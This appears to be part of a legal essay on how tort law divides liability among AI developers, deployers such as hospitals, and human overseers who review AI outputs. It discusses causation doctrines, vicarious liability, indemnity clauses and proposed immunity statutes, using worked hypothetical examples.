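Soh (2021) argues in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* that control in tort law means influence over a risk, which a party can have without directing a vehicle's speed and course. An employer controls an employee in this sense without dictating every movement. On that view, a carmaker that designs a two-second handover still controls much of the risk during those two seconds, whoever is steering. Soh writes mainly about Australian law, and this account of control does not by itself determine how a jury should divide the loss.

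### The argument that the last person to act should pay

A developer's lawyer can still borrow the intuition behind last clear chance without relying on the doctrine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The overseer had the last opportunity to prevent the harm.
2. A reasonable overseer would have used it.
3. Whoever carelessly wastes the last opportunity is the real cause of the harm.
4. Someone who is not the real cause should not have to pay.
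5. The overseer should therefore bear the whole loss, and the developer none of it.

The first premise is often true, though it fails for a two-second handover or an error that no human could have detected. The second is the ordinary question of breach. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has some basis in older law. The trial judge in *Davies* told the jury to look for the "proximate cause", and *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* cites a 1937 article on the "last-wrongdoer rule", which was once part of the law of causation but faded early in the twentieth century.

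Salmond's example of the passenger shows the flaw in the last clear chance rule. Whether the first driver's carelessness helped cause the collision cannot depend on whether the driver or the passenger is suing. The High Court of Australia concluded that the old cases had been about fairness. Sometimes the defendant was so much better placed to prevent the harm that it would be unreasonable to treat the victim as "in any real sense the author of his own harm". That is a reason to be lenient with an injured person, but it does not support a developer that was not injured and wants someone else to pay for the harm.

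A developer can still make the last-clear-chance argument under another name, by calling the overseer's lapse a *superseding cause* or the *sole proximate cause*. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, Tesla quickly described the driver's conduct as the more immediate cause, according to the Texas note.

A developer sometimes has a good defence that the overseer was the sole cause of the harm. If the overseer would have approved the output whatever the developer had done, a better design would not have prevented the harm, and the developer should not pay. The defence succeeds because the developer's failure made no difference, regardless of the order in which people acted.

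Superseding cause is harder to define. The Texas note describes *Braun v. New Hope Township* (2002), in which a farmer's tractor broke a "road closed" sign in South Dakota. The township found out and put the sign back, but lower and at the side of the road instead of the middle. Someone had an accident there a month later, and the court held that the township's faulty repair relieved the farmer of liability. A developer might compare itself to the farmer if a hospital learned that the developer's scan-reading software missed small bleeds, devised its own procedure for catching them, and then carried it out badly. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a developer can usually still fix its software after the hospital steps in.

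Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out the modern test. When someone else's independent act also helped to cause the harm, the earlier wrongdoer is liable only for harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In the scan case, selling a scan reader with no safeguard against skimming was careless because a radiologist might skim, miss an error and send a patient home with a bleed. That is what happened, so the radiologist's lapse does not relieve the developer of liability. Judge Richard Posner made the same point by saying that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot defend itself by blaming the tiger.

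Under Section 34, the developer is still not responsible for some of the things overseers do. Suppose the radiologist saw the bleed and hid it to cover up an earlier mistake. The developer would probably escape liability, because the risk of deliberate concealment is not what made it careless to omit the safeguard. The Texas note opens with a harder case, in which an AI system recommends unnecessary surgery and an anaesthetist kills the patient with the wrong dose. The two errors have little in common, but the developer would probably remain liable for a share. Surgery is dangerous partly because anaesthetists make mistakes, and that danger is one reason not to recommend it needlessly.

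### Incentives when one person acts after another

There is also an economic case for giving weight to the last opportunity. Wittman (*Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs*, 1981) and Shavell (*Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, 1983) analysed accidents in which one party acts after the other. The later party needs a reason to take care even when the earlier one has been careless. If Davies had to bear the loss simply because he was careless first, Mann's driver would have had no financial reason to slow down for the donkey. But if the later party pays for everything, the earlier one can save money by being careless and relying on the later party to prevent the harm.

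In an invented example, the AI wrongly clears ten bleeds in 10,000 scans. An attentive radiologist would catch five of them, but real radiologists, working fast and trusting the AI, catch three. Each missed bleed costs $200,000 on average, so the two avoidable misses cost $400,000. Hiding the AI's reading until the radiologist has recorded a view would prevent both misses and cost the developer 25 cents a scan, or $2,500 in total.

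If the last person to act pays for everything, the developer owes nothing for those two misses and saves nothing by spending the $2,500. If the developer pays for everything, it will build the feature, but the radiologists lose their legal reason to look. That would cost another $600,000 if they stopped catching the other three bleeds too. If the developer bears 30% of the fault, it saves $120,000 by spending $2,500, and the radiologists and their employer still have $280,000 at stake.

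Splitting the loss can leave a developer with too little incentive to prevent it. If the only way to prevent the two misses were a redesign costing $20 a scan, or $200,000 in total, the redesign would still be worth doing. But a developer who bears 30% of the loss would save only $120,000, so it would not redesign the system.

A last-actor rule would do much less harm if overseers were always careful. The developer could then never avoid liability by pointing to an overseer's lapse, and could still be liable for the five bleeds that nobody could have caught. But experiments keep finding that overseers lapse, and some of the most useful safety features work by preventing lapses. If overseers pay for every lapse, those are the features a developer has least reason to build.

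The developer's best reply is that its customer, the hospital, has to pay for its radiologists' mistakes, so it will want a system that prevents them and should be willing to pay more than 25 cents a scan for it. This incentive may well work for a large hospital with good records, but it works badly if the hospital cannot tell which systems make radiologists careless, or if the radiologists are contractors who pay for their own mistakes.

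Wittman proposed, roughly, charging the earlier party for the precautions that its carelessness forces on the later one, and charging the later party for the harm if it fails to take them. The developer would pay for the extra checking that its errors make necessary, and the radiologist would pay for the harm from bleeds that such checking should have caught. Tort law can impose only the second charge, because nobody sues over a bleed that the radiologist found in time. A hospital can recover the cost of the checking only through the price it negotiates for the system, and to do that it has to know how much checking the system needs.

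## Vicarious liability: when an employer or deployer pays for another's failure

A hospital has a more direct reason to care how well its radiologists check scans, because it usually has to pay for their mistakes. Under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

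Vicarious liability is usually justified on the grounds that the employer chooses the staff, sets the pace of work and takes the profit. The political theorist Harold Laski wrote in 1916 that letting employers ignore their servants' torts would give up "the most valuable check in the conduct of social life". Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, quotes Laski and discusses *Brouse v. United States* (1949), an early case about a human overseer. An Army plane on autopilot collided with another aircraft, and a federal court in Ohio found that the Army pilot should have kept a lookout, so the government had to pay. Lior suspects that the court was more willing to blame the pilot because the government could afford to pay.

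Vicarious liability is awkward because a victim who wants the employer's money has to prove that the employee was careless. The evidence at trial will therefore be about the employee, who will probably pay nothing.

An overseer's negligence usually falls within the scope of employment. A radiologist who skims scans is still doing the hospital's work, even if a hospital rule forbids skimming. The same is probably true of a claims reviewer who runs files through a chatbot that the insurer never approved. An employer is liable when a salesman negligently supervises a driver-assistance system while driving between two customers, but normally not when he does so while driving home, because commuting usually falls outside the scope of employment.

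### Employees and contractors

Respondeat superior covers employees but generally not independent contractors. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, stresses that the right is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Courts also consider the skill the job requires, how long the relationship lasts and whether the parties thought they were creating an employment relationship. A hospital cannot tell a radiologist what to see in a scan, but it can set the radiologist's hours, software and queue length. Courts have long treated salaried doctors as employees.

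Suppose again that the jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the hospital, 45% on the radiologist and 5% on the patient, for a loss of $1 million. If the radiologist is an employee, the hospital owes $650,000, which is its own share plus the radiologist's. If the radiologist is a contractor and each wrongdoer pays only its own share, the hospital owes $200,000.

Employment status also affects how the hospital wants the jury to divide fault. If the radiologist is an employee, the hospital pays both shares, so it gains nothing by shifting fault from its managers to the radiologist. If the radiologist is a contractor, the hospital saves $10,000 for each percentage point it shifts.

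A patient injured by a contractor's negligence may still be able to recover from the hospital under *apparent agency*. Many American courts hold a hospital liable for a contractor if the hospital presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably believed it. A patient who came to the emergency room and never met the radiologist has a good argument for apparent agency. Radiologists also usually carry malpractice insurance, so whether they are employees or contractors matters less to the patient than it would if the overseer were a freelancer paid a few cents per approval.

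### Why employers rarely sue their own staff

A hospital that pays the radiologist's $450,000 can in principle claim it back from the radiologist, a right called *indemnity*. The best-known example is *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), in which a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the firm's name, and the House of Lords let it recover the money. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

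American employers seldom sue their employees to recover damages they have paid either. Most employees could not pay, and suing them would hurt morale. The employer's liability policy often covers employees too, and an insurer generally cannot sue someone it insures. An employed overseer may therefore lose a job or a reputation after a mistake but will rarely lose much money, so any incentive the damages create works mainly through the employer.

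### How the overseer's status affects the developer

Vicarious liability moves the overseer's share to the overseer's employer. That helps the victim collect, but it usually does nothing to the developer's share. In a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own percentage, the $1 million loss works out as follows:

| Overseer | Who normally pays the overseer's $450,000 | Developer's saving if ten points of fault move from it to the overseer |
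|---|---|---|
| Radiologist on the hospital's staff | The hospital | $100,000 |
| Contractor radiologist | The radiologist or an insurer | $100,000 |
| Remote operator on the developer's staff | The developer | Nothing |
| Remote operator on a staffing company's payroll | The staffing company | $100,000 |
| Owner driving their own car | The driver or an insurer | $100,000 |

Remote operators employed by the developer are the exception. Suppose a company builds delivery robots and employs people to watch them over video links. If a robot hits a pedestrian while its operator is looking away, the company pays for both the bad software and the inattention. Blaming the operator wouldn't reduce the compensation it owes, so it has an incentive to find the cheapest way to prevent the accident, whether that is better software or fewer robots per operator.

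The developer could weaken that incentive by hiring its operators through a staffing company. The victim could argue that the developer was still the real employer, because it wrote the operators' instructions, decided how many robots each of them watched and could have any of them removed. Those facts are good evidence that it had a right to control the work. If the court disagrees, the staffing company is liable for the operators' share of the damages, even though it had no say over the software.

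A private driver has no employer to hold liable. George McGee's share of the compensation in *Benavides v. Tesla* was about $86.4 million, and hardly any private drivers are insured for that much. But some states hold a car's owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with permission. In Florida, someone who lends a friend a car with a driver-assistance system can be liable for the friend's failure to watch the road.

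### When a careful overseer misses the error

If the bleed was too faint for a careful radiologist to see, the radiologist committed no tort, so the hospital is not vicariously liable.

*Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on private law, argues that this gap will widen as AI systems replace employees. The hospital must pay for a human reader's careless mistake, but an AI system cannot commit a tort for which the hospital would be liable. The chapter argues that tort law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that carries the same risk as the old way of working.

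In a hypothetical example, a hospital's radiologists carelessly miss ten bleeds a year, and the hospital pays an average of $200,000 for each, or $2 million in total. It then gives the first reading to an AI system that misses eight bleeds a year, none of which the radiologist checking its work could reasonably have caught. Patients as a group are slightly better off, but the hospital now pays nothing. It would also pay nothing if the system missed 12, so it would save money by adopting a system that injured more people.

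The developer might still be liable for a defect in the system, but proving a defect would be much harder and more expensive for the patient than proving a radiologist's carelessness.

### The deployer's own negligence

A patient can often avoid the problem by proving that the hospital itself was careless. American courts recognise claims for negligent hiring, training and supervision. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a hospital owes its patients a duty to select competent doctors and to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls.

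German tort law relies on this approach much more heavily, because an employer there is liable for its staff only if it was itself at fault. The law presumes that fault unless the employer proves otherwise. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, works out what the rule requires when people and AI systems make decisions together. A business must carefully select, instruct and supervise its staff, do much the same for its AI systems, and coordinate the two. The duty to coordinate is the most useful one for the scan case, because a competent radiologist and a good scan reader can still work badly together.

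The business only has to do what is "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer uses experiments to show what is possible. In one, by Jussupow and colleagues, physicians diagnosed about 77% of cases correctly without AI advice, and about 55% when the advice was wrong. They seemed better at ignoring wrong advice if they had already made their own assessment. In another, by Liel and Zalmanson, people matched objects by length, a task that a control group got right about 98% of the time. Participants followed wrong advice in about 27% of the tasks when they thought it came from an AI. They did so less often when a second AI system gave the right answer, or when they were told that the work was important.

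Mayrhofer uses results like these to derive measures a court could expect of an employer, such as making staff write down their own view before seeing the machine's advice, showing them advice from more than one system, and training them to question both the machine's judgment and their own. A large hospital should do more than a small clinic because it can bear the burden of each measure more easily. Checking is also more useful when the person and the machine work in different ways, because a radiologist who looks for the same things as the AI will tend to miss the same bleeds.

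Some of these measures can backfire. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human adviser, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. A hospital that shows its radiologists every error the AI makes may therefore teach them to override correct flags. It may be safer to teach them about their own failures, which is the kind of feedback the programmers received before they caught more defects. A court should give an employer some room to choose among these measures.

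An impossible workload can excuse the radiologist, but imposing it can be negligence by the hospital itself. To win a direct negligence claim against the hospital, the patient must still prove that someone would have found this bleed under a sensible workload. If the hospital did everything right and the error was undetectable, this claim fails too.

In some states, an employer can keep a jury from considering its own negligence by admitting vicarious liability. California's supreme court held in *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011) that a trucking company's admission barred a separate claim for negligent hiring, since the company would be paying for its driver's fault anyway. If a court applied that rule to the scan case, the hospital's separate 20% would disappear. If the jurors kept the other shares in proportion, the radiologist would have 56.25% of the fault, and the hospital would pay $562,500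 instead of $650,000. The developer would pay $75,000 more. The jury might also hear much less about the 400-scan shift, and so think worse of the radiologist. It is unclear whether the rule extends to a claim that the employer overloaded a competent employee. Georgia's supreme court rejected a similar rule in 2020.

A proposed European Union directive would have given employers another reason to have a person review an AI system's advice. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims of AI systems with disclosure and proof. But its preamble suggested that it would not apply when a person had assessed the AI's advice before acting on it, on the theory that victims could trace the harm to that person. Mayrhofer objects that tracing the harm to somebody is easy compared with proving what the person and the organisation should have done differently. In February 2025, the Commission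 announced that it was withdrawing the proposal.

### Duties that a deployer cannot delegate

A party with a *non-delegable duty* can pay someone else to perform it but remains liable if that person is careless. In *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013), a girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable for any negligence by the contractors, because it had taken charge of a child and handed over part of its own job. Alaska's supreme court held in *Jackson v. Power* (1987) that a hospital could not escape liability for emergency room care by using contractors, although the legislature later narrowed that rule.

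If reading emergency scans is a non-delegable duty, the hospital pays the contractor radiologist's $450,000. A hospital that lets an AI system do the first reading has arguably delegated part of the reading to the developer, and would then answer for the developer's carelessness too. A court could equally decide that the hospital had merely bought equipment, as it buys scanners. On either view, the hospital is liable only if somebody was careless, so a non-delegable duty does not solve the problem of the undetectable error.

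The doctrine can also work against overseers. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed after a garage repaired them badly. She had no way of knowing, but California's supreme court held her liable because a car owner's duty to keep the brakes in order is non-delegable. A court that treated driving software like brakes could make the owner of a self-driving car pay a pedestrian for the carmaker's negligence. The owner could then try to recover the money from the carmaker, but would have to fund and prove that claim.

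### Treating the AI system as an employee

The most direct way to close the gap is to treat the AI system as an employee. Lior compares an AI system to a human agent with no money and would make the principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts) pay, since the principal can insure against accidents, train the agent better or use it less. The relationship also has many of the traditional signs of employment, since the principal assigns the tasks and the system does nothing else. Lior points out that an employer is not responsible for a human servant's private life, while an AI system is an agent from the moment somebody switches it on. Arguments about whether the system was acting within the scope of its employment would mostly disappear.

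In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes applying the existing rules about employees to any algorithm that a corporation substantially controls and substantially benefits from. A hospital that uses an algorithm to read scans clearly benefits. Its control is more doubtful, because it can switch the system off or change its settings but cannot retrain it. The developer has more control and benefits through its fees, so both the hospital and the developer might count as employers.

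The strongest objection is that respondeat superior requires a tort, and nobody has settled what would count as carelessness by a machine. Suppose that radiologists carelessly miss three obvious bleeds in every 10,000 scans, and an AI system misses one. There are at least three ways to judge the system:

- Comparing each reading with what a careful radiologist would have seen makes the hospital liable for the one bleed. It pays a third of what it would have paid with human readers, which is a sensible reward for buying a better system.
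- Comparing the system's overall record with that of a typical radiologist makes the hospital liable for nothing, even if a medical student could have spotted the bleed.
- Making the hospital pay for every injury that the system fails to prevent would include bleeds too faint for anyone to see. The hospital would owe nothing for those if a person had read the scan.

Comparison with a careful human is probably the best of these tests for an AI that reads scans, and it is the closest to how negligence law treats people, who get no credit for years of good work. It also fits the idea of a tech-impartial rule. But it provides no standard for a tool that finds patterns no person can see, the kind that worried Selbst. *Tort Law and AI* proposes a statute that would impose vicarious liability for AI systems in commercial settings, which would at least spare courts from pretending that a program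 had committed a tort.

Existing agency law is another obstacle. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Its official comments add that a computer program is an instrument of the people who use it and cannot be a principal or an agent. Lior accepts that AI systems are not real servants and cannot consent, and uses agency only as an analogy for choosing who should pay. That answers the formal objection, but Lior acknowledges that it invites another, which is that a legislature could impose strict liability without treating AI systems as agents.

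In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a student post about corporate liability, Brady objects that a human employee can depart from the company's plans, while an AI system carries out the company's own design. Brady would therefore treat the system as part of the company. The result for a victim may be much the same, but the argument fits a firm that built its own system better than a hospital that bought one. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, tests models of vicarious liability against criteria that include good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most fail.

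Under an AI-as-employee rule, the patient could recover from the hospital for the AI's mistake without proving that the radiologist overseeing the AI was careless, so the patient's lawyer would have less reason to blame the radiologist. But if the hospital alone counted as the AI's employer, it might have to pay for the mistakes of a system it could not repair. The developer would pay only if the hospital or the patient could bring a separate claim against it.

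### What courts have said about AI acting for a business

The tribunal decided the Air Canada chatbot case on ordinary negligence, although the case is often cited as a step toward treating AI systems as employees. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death in 2022, relying on the chatbot's wrong advice that passengers could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*) and awarded $650.88 in damages.

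On that reasoning, Air Canada was liable for its own carelessness, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be an employee. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Nobody at the airline was checking the chatbot's answers before customers saw them, so the tribunal also did not address how to treat an overseer.

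Human reviewers matter much more in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's "agents", and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue claims that the software disadvantaged protected groups.

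The alleged agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, not its software. Vicarious liability usually makes a principal pay for its agent's wrongs, but these plaintiffs want the agent to pay instead of its principals. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on June 22, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability. If the plaintiffs prove their case, Workday will be liable for its own conduct on the employers' behalf.

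Workday's defence relies heavily on the role of the recruiters who use its software. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to refuse to let applicants sue as a class and to break up an existing group of more than 15,000 people with age discrimination claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also said there was no evidence that its AI features had scored most of the people in the group. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

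If Lin accepts Workday's argument about recruiters, a human in the loop will protect a developer even when the human contributes little, because few applicants could afford to prove how one recruiter treated one score. The argument has some merit, though, because some recruiters may read every application, and it would be wrong to assume without evidence that they all rubber-stamp the scores.

Chang proposes deciding whether a vendor is an agent by how much weight its software's output carries in practice. A vendor whose recommendations recruiters almost never override would be an agent, just as if its software rejected applicants by itself, while a vendor that supplies a searchable database would not. Applicants could support a claim of agency by pointing to rejections that came too fast for anyone to have read the application, or to advertising about how much reviewing time the product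 saves. The test looks workable, but a low override rate is ambiguous, because recruiters may not be paying attention or the system may usually be right.

No court appears to have divided responsibility yet between a business whose AI agent caused harm and the person who was supposed to review the agent's actions. *Benavides* came close, but McGee was supervising the car for himself, not for Tesla. *Mobley* does not involve dividing fault by percentage, and the employers whose recruiters did the reviewing are not defendants.

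One reason for the lack of cases is probably that the division often makes no difference to the victim. When an employee approves a harmful action by the company's own AI agent, the company pays for both its own negligence and the employee's, so no one needs to work out the employee's share of the fault. That share becomes worth litigating when the reviewer is a contractor, a customer or someone else's employee, because the company can save money by blaming the reviewer.

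## Statutes, contracts and professional rules that assign responsibility in advance

A company that expects to argue about a reviewer's share of the fault can try to settle the question before anyone gets hurt, either through a contract with its customers or by persuading a legislature to pass a statute. The choice matters most to injured strangers, because a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, while a statute can take away anyone's claim. Judges and professional bodies also have older rules about who is responsible for a tool's mistakes, and these mostly put the burden on the overseer.

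### The doctor as learned intermediary

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product may injure. For prescription drugs and medical devices, nearly every American state makes an exception, the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which the manufacturer only has to give an adequate warning to the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If courts apply the doctrine to AI systems that read scans, a developer can satisfy its duty to warn by telling radiologists that the system tends to miss small bleeds. A patient's claim that the developer should have warned them directly would then fail, even though the patient never agreed to this arrangement.

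The doctrine covers only claims about warnings, so the patient can still argue that a reasonable developer would have hidden the AI's reading until the radiologist had recorded a view. The warning also has to be good enough for a doctor to act on, and "check every reading" doesn't help a radiologist know which readings to distrust.

Warning the doctor may also not be enough when someone else controls the risk. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a surgeon's first unsupervised prostate operation with a surgical robot led to serious complications. Washington's supreme court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought the robot. On that reasoning, a developer who knows that radiologists miss more errors late in a shift should tell the hospital, which sets the length of shifts.

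### Lawyers who sign what an AI wrote

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000, even though LoDuca didn't know that Schwartz had used ChatGPT. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, because she thought fines were not deterring anyone.

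This strictness is easier to defend for lawyers than it would be for radiologists. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists, so under the Hand formula the check is almost always worth making. Making the signer responsible for every error works much less well when a careful expert could miss the error.

Sanctions against a lawyer do not limit anyone else's claim, so a client who loses a case because of invented citations can still sue for malpractice. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, breaking a rule of professional conduct does not by itself prove negligence, but it may be evidence of it. Rule 11 normally makes the law firm responsible along with the lawyer, much as vicarious liability would. It does not apply to the AI developer, because the developer did not sign the court filing.

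### Terms of use and indemnities

In their terms of use, developers of AI services typically warn customers that outputs may be wrong, tell them to check those outputs, and cap their own liability. American courts mostly enforce such terms between businesses when the loss is purely financial. If an employee approves a very costly purchase by an AI agent, the company may therefore recover only a small sum from the developer, often linked to the fees the company has paid.

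Courts are much less willing to enforce these terms when someone is physically injured. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Helen Henningsen was driving a new Plymouth when the steering failed. Her husband had signed a contract that limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts. New Jersey's supreme court refused to enforce the limit and let her recover damages, although she was not a party to the contract. The *Restatement (Third)* now takes the same position on disclaimers by sellers of new products when someone is hurt. The patient in the scan case could challenge the developer's terms even more easily, having neither bought nor used the scan reader.

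The contract terms may still be raised at the patient's trial. A clause requiring human review helps the developer show that the hospital knew it had to provide that review. The patient can use the same clause to show that the developer expected errors and was relying on somebody to catch them.

An *indemnity clause* doesn't affect the patient's claim, but it changes who ultimately bears the loss. Suppose the hospital has promised to repay the developer for any claim over the use of the scan reader. If the jury again puts 30% of the fault on the developer, the developer pays the patient $300,000 and then recovers it from the hospital. Many courts apply such a clause to the developer's own negligence only if the wording is clear. If the clause holds, the developer bears none of the loss, whatever percentage the jury assigns it, unless the hospital cannot pay. A large hospital group may be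 able to refuse the clause or demand a better design in return, but a small clinic probably has to accept the developer's terms.

### Bills that would give developers immunity

Unlike a contract, a statute could stop the patient from suing the developer. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would make developers immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client.

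To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a model card describing its training data, testing and limitations. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures. A developer that discovered a serious new failure would have 30 days to update these documents, and would lose its immunity if missing the deadline caused harm. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and would not block claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

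The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) said that professionals would keep their duty to "verify the system's outputs" under her bill. The argument for protecting developers from liability in return for disclosure is that a radiologist can check an AI much better after learning where it fails, and many developers now publish too little for that. But the bill would extend the idea behind the learned intermediary doctrine from warnings to design. A developer could document that radiologists tend to skim its AI's "clear" readings, leave out a 25-cent feature that would make them look at the scan first, and owe nothing unless a court found that reckless. The same document would strengthen the case against a radiologist who had read it and skimmed anyway.

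The bill defines a learned professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". The patient could argue that a radiologist signing 400 scans a day exercised no such judgment, so the developer has no immunity. If a court agreed, the developer would lose its immunity in just those cases where the overseer had done the least. A court could also read the phrase as describing the profession in general, in which case the argument would fail.

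The immunity would block claims by strangers as well as clients. If an engineer used an AI tool to design a footbridge for a city and the bridge collapsed on a passer-by, the passer-by could not sue the tool's developer.

The bill does not say what a jury should do with an immune developer's share of the fault. Suppose the shares are again 30% for the developer, 20% for the hospital, 45% for a radiologist on its staff and 5% for the patient, in a state with several liability. The $1 million loss then works out as follows:

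| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $300,000 | $650,000 | $950,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the developer | $0 | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Developer immune, jury still counts its fault | $0 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Developer immune, jury ignores its fault | $0 | about $929,000 | about $929,000 |

The RISE Act is unlikely to pass in its present form. The tracker in AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, although Lummis's successors could reintroduce it.

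Florida legislators considered a broader immunity for the makers of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Under the Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), a maker would not be liable for a system's design, warnings or performance unless the plaintiff proved one of four exceptions by clear and convincing evidence:

- A known manufacturing defect in a hardware component directly caused the harm.
- The system broke an applicable federal safety standard for such systems.
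- The system was operating outside the conditions it was designed for.
- The maker committed fraud or intentionally concealed a known and dangerous defect.

The third exception would not have applied in *Benavides v. Tesla*, even though George McGee was using Autopilot on a road that its manual ruled out. Under the bill, such design limits do not apply to Level 1 or Level 2 systems, and Autopilot is Level 2. The plaintiffs would probably have had to prove fraud or concealment. If they failed, they could have collected only from McGee, who is unlikely to have $86.4 million. The statute would have bound them even though they had never bought anything from Tesla.

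Injured bystanders might have challenged such a law under Florida's constitution, which guarantees access to the courts. In *Kluger v. White* (1973), the state's supreme court held that the legislature cannot abolish a long-established right to sue without providing a reasonable alternative or showing an overpowering public need. The bill was also badly drafted, because one subsection barred most claims for breach of warranty while another provided that the section did not limit them.

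The bill died in the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, according to the Florida Senate. Electrek reports that legislators can refile it next session and that its sponsor, Tom Leek, is tentatively in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The statute restricts defendants and takes nothing from victims, so it doesn't raise the problem of binding strangers who never agreed to it.

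California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm, probably changes few results. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which that defence had succeeded, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make a victim's case easier to prove.

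AB 316 also does little for overseers. The industry group Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude evidence of other people's fault. The Senate then amended it, and the final version expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A developer can't tell a California jury that the AI acted on its own, but it can still say that the radiologist should have caught the mistake. Air Canada similarly argued that Jake Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

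The ban also covers overseers, because a radiologist who relies on an AI scan reader has "used" it. A radiologist sued in California over a missed bleed cannot raise the defense that the AI caused the harm on its own, but can still contest breach and causation by arguing that no careful radiologist would have seen the bleed.

### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects one group of overseers, but only from criminal charges. It defines a *user-in-charge* as a person who could take control of an authorised automated vehicle but is not controlling it while it drives itself. That person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. As the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, each vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity that is responsible for how it drives. McGee would not have qualified as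 a user-in-charge, because Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road.

The immunity normally ends when the vehicle has told the user to take over and a set transition period has run out, so the length of that period largely determines how much protection the user gets. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compared British, French and Singaporean models before the Act passed, and recommended testing whether people can regain control in the time allowed. It also criticised permanent human oversight as a crude fix that clashes with human psychology and can produce scapegoats.

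Under the Act, if the vehicle's earlier driving leads to an offence after the user has taken control, the user keeps their immunity unless their own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver. A user who takes control two seconds before a crash should therefore be safe from prosecution. But the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time, which may be difficult without the vehicle's data.

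The immunity does not cover damages, so it does not reduce an injured pedestrian's right to compensation. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove who was careless. The insurer must also compensate an injured user-in-charge, unless the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

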